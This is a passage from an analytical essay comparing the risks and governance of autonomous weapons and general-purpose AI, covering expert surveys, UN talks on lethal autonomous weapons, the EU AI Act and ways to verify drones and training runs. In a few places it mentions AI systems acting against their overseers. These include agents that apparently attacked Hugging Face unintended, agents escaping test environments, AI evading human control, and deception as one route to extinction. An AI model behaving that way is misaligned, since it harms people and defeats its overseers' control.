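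RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examined how AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or geoengineering, meaning deliberate change to the climate. The researchers found that causing extinction by any of these routes would be extremely difficult, because people are numerous, widely dispersed and adaptable. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if every existing warhead exploded. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

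The researchers still could not rule extinction out. An AI might, for example, arrange the production of gases that warm the atmosphere far more strongly than carbon dioxide. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over important physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

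The last item on the list would be especially hard to achieve, because computers still depend on people. Governments could also monitor the items on the list, since each would probably take time to develop.

The study did not examine drones as a separate route, although armed robots could hunt the survivors of a pandemic. It also set a very high bar by asking about extinction. A disease that killed 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, would not meet it. Killing that many people with drones at a 10% success rate would take 800 million drones, or 100 years of Ukraine's estimated capacity. If general-purpose AI could help someone make and release such a disease, its maximum harm could therefore be much greater than that of drones, even if it could never cause extinction. The laboratory trial with novices did not settle whether AI could provide that help.

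### What the scientific reviews cover

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only general-purpose AI, and only "emerging risks", which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". Its chapters on risk discuss crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Unlike the previous edition, it does not cover bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. None of its chapters is about military use.

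The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), more explicitly excluded lethal autonomous weapons from its scope as a use of narrow AI, and said that other forums covered them. It also acknowledged that narrow AI can pose significant risks.

Other reviews limit their scope in similar ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants, focuses on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Chinese-led project with international contributors, calls military uses an important part of AI safety but does not examine them.

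These limits are a reasonable way to keep a review manageable, but a reader could mistake them for a ranking of risks. Readers can't tell how dangerous the writers of an AI safety report think drones are from the fact that it doesn't mention them. A review that excludes narrow AI leaves out a munition's classifier but not a language model that proposes targets, while one that excludes military settings leaves out both.

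### National threat assessments

The US intelligence agencies published their *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* on 18 March, and it reflects the views of all of them, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The assessment covers both categories, but in different ways. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) divides it into three broad parts, on the homeland, technological challenges and other sources of threat. AI appears in the technology part, as a critical emerging technology alongside quantum computing. The Odessa Journal reports that the assessment also describes how cheap strike weapons, especially drones, are changing warfare and the balance of power.

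Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, told senators that the assessment follows an existing structure of priorities, so the order of its topics is not a ranking by expected deaths. The assessment also mainly covers the coming year, which favours threats that have already appeared. A drone that can hit an American base this year belongs in it, but an AI that might escape control in 2030 may not.

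British assessments also make the two risks hard to compare. The government's *National Risk Register* (2023) scored acute risks, including a malicious drone incident, for likelihood and impact. It listed AI among chronic risks, which develop over a long time and which it did not score. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said in his annual speech on threats that the service was also considering future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was not predicting scenarios like those in films. The speech shows that MI5 takes loss of control seriously, but not how it ranks that risk against drones.

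### Developers' danger thresholds

AI companies also make their own assessments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Adding safeguards for this reason does not mean that a company has shown its model to be dangerous.

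The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach the highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this in AISI's Zero Energy test, although the conditions favoured the attacker.

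None of the three categories covers a model's ability to direct armed drones. A company could therefore report that its model is below every threshold while an army uses the model to choose targets. The thresholds measure what a model can do, but the number of people harmed also depends on who uses it and how well others defend themselves. Drone makers publish no comparable thresholds, such as a limit on how many drones one person may control.

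### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct ranking. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

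The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

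| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The three highest risks are too close to rank. They have the same average severity, and their margins of error overlap, running from about 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12% to 22% for competition.

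The survey also cannot show whether autonomous weapons are more dangerous than general-purpose AI, because its "weapons and cyberattacks" category includes both. The category covers autonomous weapons, malicious software, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons developed or used with the help of AI. If autonomous weapons had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else in the category had an independent 20% chance, the total would be about 21%. Chances of 7% and 15% would give the same total. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns about this kind of grouping, arguing that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another and that writers should say exactly which systems they mean.

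Another difficulty is that a risk can reach the threshold for catastrophe without killing anyone. Ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya, by the White House's estimate, would cause $100 billion in damage, while a drone attack that killed 100,000 people might fall short of the threshold. An expert who gave cyberattacks a high chance of catastrophe might therefore have been thinking mainly of economic damage.

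Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, more of them chose weapons and cyberattacks than any other risk, but only 26.8% did so.

The probabilities may be too high because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people may worry more than other experts. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people, so they are not directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of experts' beliefs, not as verified frequencies.

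A new survey could answer the question better by asking separately about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and biological weapons, counting only deaths, and using several thresholds, such as 10,000, 1 million and 100 million. Experts might well rank drones first at the lowest threshold and general-purpose AI first at the highest. Including military specialists would also help, since people who study language models may know little about air defence.

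### Whether each field neglects the other

Maas and colleagues found that research on global catastrophes had paid relatively little attention to military AI and had concentrated on future systems with general abilities. They also found that the debate on autonomous weapons mostly concerned law and human dignity, and that few people had asked how many deaths such weapons could cause. Aguirre and Turchin did make estimates, but both relied on rough assumptions about price and success.

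Writers on weapons also limit their scope. Aguirre concentrates on machines that use physical force and leaves out cyberweapons and software that advises people. Maas and colleagues leave out AGI. Aguirre says many AI governance bodies avoid military questions because doing so makes agreement easier. He thinks this postpones the hardest problem, because a dangerous race to build AGI would also involve national security.

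Such limits are usually open and sensible, so calling most of them "neglect" would be too harsh. What they leave out matters more when the categories overlap. A general-purpose model that suggests targets to an army is not an autonomous weapon if people approve the strikes. No chapter of *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers such a model directly, though the chapters on reliability and human autonomy apply to it indirectly. Researchers have studied such models, for example in the simulated nuclear crises, but no major assessment has estimated how many people they could kill.

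## How arms control treats each category

Weapons treaties usually ban either possessing an object or pursuing a purpose. Banning the object can work well for a purpose-built weapon, but neither method fits general-purpose AI.

### Bans on objects and bans on purposes

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans any mine designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to injure or kill people. A 1995 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Both define the banned weapon by its design, so a lawyer can apply either definition to a blueprint without knowing who will use the weapon or why.

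Whether a weapon is legal under such a ban can depend on a small detail. The Claymore is a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. The Mine Ban Treaty allows it if a soldier sets it off, but not if a tripwire does. The explosive and the steel are the same in both cases, and a soldier can attach the tripwire in minutes.

Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends mainly on its intended use. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but water companies need it as a disinfectant. The convention therefore treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI. The rule also covers chemicals invented after 1993.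 The new molecules that drug-discovery software proposed in the 2022 experiment were not on any official list, but anyone who made one to kill people would still be making a chemical weapon.

Quantities help inspectors judge what a chemical is for. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in some inks, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. An ink company that used two tonnes a year and stored 200 tonnes would have to explain why it kept so much.

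A treaty can ban a purpose-built system outright because its purpose is clear from its design and civilians rarely need it. Autonomy makes the banned weapon harder to define. Conn (2025) points out that people usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, but designers can add autonomy to weapons of every type. A treaty on autonomous weapons therefore has to describe what a system does rather than a particular kind of missile or drone.

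An object ban on general-purpose AI would also prevent its useful work, since a model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for a defender. A purpose ban is hard to apply because users choose their purposes after the developer releases the model, and the weights are the same whatever those purposes are. The quantity of use is also little evidence of purpose, because a long hacking attempt with an open model costs too little to stand out on a programmer's bill.

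A ban based on purpose can cover what people make with a model's help. Nerve gas, for example, is illegal whether the recipe came from a chemist or a chatbot. But such a ban doesn't cover loss of control well, because harm can happen without anyone intending it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though no one at OpenAI wanted them to.

### The definition that governments agreed on

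The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). From 2024 to 2026 the group had to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains. An instrument can range from a treaty to a political declaration, so states could negotiate the wording without first deciding whether it would bind them.

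Officially, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed the previous evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that keeps the official date from changing.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system changed during the talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". According to Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), the chair's draft of June 2026 replaced "a human operator" with "a human operating the system". By the last day, the text used the words "is capable of".

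Before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch explained that those words mattered because the definition depended on what a system could do, according to a UN machine transcript. He said the group had not adopted proposals to define such systems by their designed purpose or primary function. A Kargu-2 with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if an operator steered it during a particular attack. To decide whether the rules applied to the drones in Libya, lawyers would need to know whether the drones had that mode, not how they chose their targets. It is less clear whether a piloted drone is already "capable" if its owner could add the mode with a software update.

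The definition excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch said this meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects to attack, the definition applies. It would cover a munition that searches an area for trucks, but not a drone whose pilot has already locked onto one car. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction.

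Some delegations thought this exclusion was too generous. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. A crew might identify a column of five trucks and launch a munition that takes 90 minutes to arrive. At 60 km/h, the trucks could be 90 km away by then, and five others could be on the same road. Bangladesh preferred the phrase "a group of specific targets", which would mean a person had chosen every target in the group.

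Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force, and Panama replied that the laws of war also protect civilians from injury and their property from damage. The December draft avoided the problem by covering weapons that can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

### What the text prohibits, and what it lost

The December draft prohibited three uses of autonomous weapons:

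- using a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason
- using a weapon "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require
- attacking civilians or civilian objects

These prohibitions mostly apply existing law to a new weapon. The draft's restrictions were more specific. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and said that states should limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A munition's crew can already set all four limits before launch. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can deactivate or destroy itself, and a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including through machine learning during use, without human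 intervention.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers worried about the word "significantly". Others wanted the draft to require legal reviews, testing and training, rather than only recommend them. Some also wanted it to require new training and technical support whenever an AI system is modified. For an army that retrains its software every few weeks, this last requirement would be one of the most demanding in the text.

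The text became weaker on the last day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which cites the *Washington Post*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version left out:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- international law other than the laws of war
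- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The adopted text still requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Dropping "predictability" may matter less than it seems if the text still bans weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, because an unpredictable weapon would almost certainly violate that ban. Dropping traceability is probably more serious, because without records of how a weapon chose its target, investigators may be unable to tell whether anyone broke the other rules.

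IANS also reports that the two delegations removed a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The definition already excludes software that only proposes targets to people, however briefly they check the targets. The text could cover a general-purpose model on board a drone as one component of the weapon, but it would not cover a model that ranks targets at a headquarters.

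Governments have started to discuss those wider military uses of AI in other forums. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the first informal UN exchanges on military AI in general, held in Geneva in June. The United States also promotes a political declaration with ten measures for all military uses of AI, but the declaration is not a treaty.

### What each side wanted

Russia thinks existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Russia accepts that people should control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how. Like Arkin, it also argues that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war, but it lacks the evidence to show this.

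In a submission for the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, the United States wrote that "IHL applies to the use of any weapon system", meaning international humanitarian law, or the laws of war. In early October 2026 it proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

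Existing law applies to every weapon, so the American and Russian argument is partly right. But the law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search without contact or how large an area it may cover, so two armies could set very different limits and both claim to follow the law.

States that want a treaty say they have talked long enough. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". It wanted negotiations to start from the September text, although it thought the text fell well below expectations. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for African states, also called for binding rules.

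The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The Mine Ban Treaty uses nearly the same wording, and the ICRC's proposal would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons themselves, as that treaty bans anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

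It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers may be a lawful target, but it becomes a civilian bus again when they get off. A weapon that recognises only the shape of a bus cannot detect that change. The rule would therefore prevent some errors that a classifier is least able to avoid. It would also rule out many ordinary trucks and cars that armies attack in Ukraine, which helps explain why military powers resist it.

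China supports developing rules within the CCW, but Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that it maintains a calculated ambiguity. China says it favours a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, without specifying when that will be.

Votes at the United Nations show how far the majority has moved.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution called for |
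|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the UN Secretary-General |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are full General Assembly votes, taken from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The October 2026 vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the 2026 resolution, and China abstained. Support was about as high as in 2024, although the 2026 resolution called for much more.

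Voting for a resolution doesn't commit a state to a treaty. By early September, only 76 states had said they supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. About 100 backed binding rules at the conference in November.

### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol (Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, 2026).

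Russia first objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. This forced delegates to continue in informal meetings. Russia then demanded changes to the report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures.

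Delegates reached a compromise shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after a headline had prematurely reported a collapse. The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on reporting by *The Guardian*, says states must "elaborate by consensus". Russia or any other member can therefore still block the result.

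All sides compromised. The timetable is closer to the one year campaigners wanted than to the five Washington wanted, but the United States and Russia avoided any promise of a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity. According to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, Rain Liivoja of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security said nobody had wanted the decision but everyone could grudgingly accept it.

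States that want a treaty have other options. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members, at least 65, call a conference to negotiate a protocol. The 70 members that supported negotiations in September would be enough. But the CCW requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the original convention in 1980, which was by consensus, so the same few states might block the text at the new conference.

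A group of states could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Some members also leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have done since late 2025. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could reduce their spread and make their use less acceptable, but it would probably not limit the largest arsenals.

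### Rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union has the most detailed binding law on general-purpose AI. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

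This threshold measures training compute, not a model's purpose or ability. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 was well above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 was below it, although the two models scored almost the same. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold individually, but someone first has to notice that the model is capable enough.

The AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover a munition's classifier. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties under the act even if an army is also a customer, but the act doesn't regulate how the army uses the model. A model that proposes targets to officers can therefore fall outside both the act's rules on use and the CCW's definition.

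In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the same amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Neither change extended the act to military systems.

The United States has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If an auditor discovered that a company's agents were escaping their test environments, nobody would have the legal power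 under the accord to make the company stop. On 4 October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. After a summit in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Beijing called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump and Xi Jinping met again during the week of the CCW conference, and Antena 3 reports that Washington said the two had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. An incident channel could help with both categories. If agents from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the US government had not ordered it.

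None of these measures limits how capable a model may become. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes such a limit by capping training at 10²⁷ operations, about 15 times the estimate for GPT-5. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 advanced chips would need over nine months to reach the cap.

The cap is closer to an object ban than to a purpose ban, because it applies whatever the developer intends. Its main weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with less computing, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. Governments would have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep it effective, and each reduction could start a new argument over who benefits.

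### What an inspector could see

The Mine Ban Treaty has no permanent inspectors and relies mostly on members' own reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation that inspects factories and has verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Unlike a chemical in a tank, a drone's software may change within an hour of an inspection.

An inspector who opened a drone could see its camera, processor and antenna. One with a camera and processor but no antenna is almost certainly meant to fly without an operator, like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia. But a drone with an antenna might use its processor only for terminal guidance, or it might choose its own targets, and the parts could be identical in both cases. Even if the inspector copied the software and found nothing illegal, the army could install a different version later.

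Reading the software would also be politically difficult. When the GGE was about to adopt its text, Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, said that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Other manufacturers would have the same objection, because an enemy who learned what a classifier responds to could design better decoys.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution. Armies would record the evidence that a person had ordered each attack and keep the records secret. They would give an international body only a hash, a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code, so an army could not secretly alter the record if investigators questioned an attack.

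This would work best for drones that send video to a pilot. A single-use munition that has lost its link destroys its own record when it explodes. Investigators could treat a missing record as suspicious, but jamming could leave an honest army without records too, and a dishonest army could falsely blame jamming. An army could also have an operator press a button without looking, and the record would still show a human order.

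A large data centre is much easier to find than a drone workshop. The 20,000 chips in the earlier GPT-5 calculation would draw 28 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Inspectors could look for the power lines and cooling equipment, and compare the number of chips with the manufacturer's sales records. But 2,000 chips, enough for Kimi K2.5, would need only about 3 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

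Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. The same hardware can train a new model, run an existing one for customers or forecast the weather. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine some of the chips, and the company would have to show that each snapshot came from a training run it had declared.

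Because a large training run uses many chips, inspectors would not have to examine them all. Suppose a company has a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a training run. If inspectors checked 150 chips at random, they would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from the secret run (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The same sample size would work equally well for finding illegal software on 2% of a million drones. But the drones' owner could remove the software before the inspection and reinstall it afterwards, whereas a company could not finish a three-month training run overnight. For the method to work, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and the chips would need to keep records that the company can't falsify.

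| What an inspector asks | Drone | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Hard to tell if many small workshops build drones | Easy for large sites, hard for a few thousand chips |
| What could it do? | The parts give clues, but the software decides | The number of chips limits how fast it can train a model |
| What has it done? | Requires records of each attack | Requires records from the chips |
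| How fast can the owner change it? | Minutes, with an update | Months to train a leading model, hours to copy one |

Inspections of data centres could help to enforce a cap on training, but once a model exists, someone can copy its weights and run them at another site. Inspectors can check how a developer trains a model much more easily than they can check who has it or what it does. They can count drones but have trouble checking whether the drones are autonomous.

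### Whether weapons rules are practice for general AI

Aguirre claims that governing autonomous weapons is practice for governing general AI. The two problems have much in common. In both, states fear that a rival will gain an advantage by ignoring the rules, and people want to keep control of systems that work faster than humans do. The United States, China and Russia matter in both. If these countries cannot agree that a person should control a drone, they seem much less likely to agree to limit AI that they expect to win wars or transform their economies.

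The GGE's work has already provided some useful practice in defining a technology that keeps changing. The group chose a definition based on what a system can do rather than what it was designed for. Drafters of AI rules face the same choice, and those who use computing power as a proxy for ability have to keep revising that measure. Narrow agreements on human control are also possible. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but it shows that the two governments can endorse a principle without first agreeing on a definition of AI.

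The claim is weaker for verification. An inspector trained to examine drones would know little about checking a training run. The rules would also bind different groups, because armies operate autonomous weapons while companies build most general-purpose models. Governments can regulate companies at home without persuading 127 other states. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law in force, while states have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW for twelve years without agreeing on binding rules. But the EU moved faster partly because it left out military uses, so its success doesn't show that the military problem can wait.

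States that oppose binding rules have also learned from practice that procedural objections and the consensus requirement can delay such rules for years with little downside, and they could use the same methods in talks on general-purpose AI. Advocates of a treaty may have learned to prepare a forum where no single state can block the others, though this helps less when the states that refuse to join own most of the advanced chips.

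The United States and China could practise more directly by each letting inspectors test chip records at one data centre that does no secret work, or by using their new incident channel to report accidents with both drones and AI agents. Neither step would depend on the CCW, whose experts have until late 2028 to finish their work. AI agents solved Zero Energy only eight months after the first complete solution of AISI's 32-step attack, so an agreement on general-purpose AI that waited for the weapons talks to finish could come too late for the systems it was meant to control.
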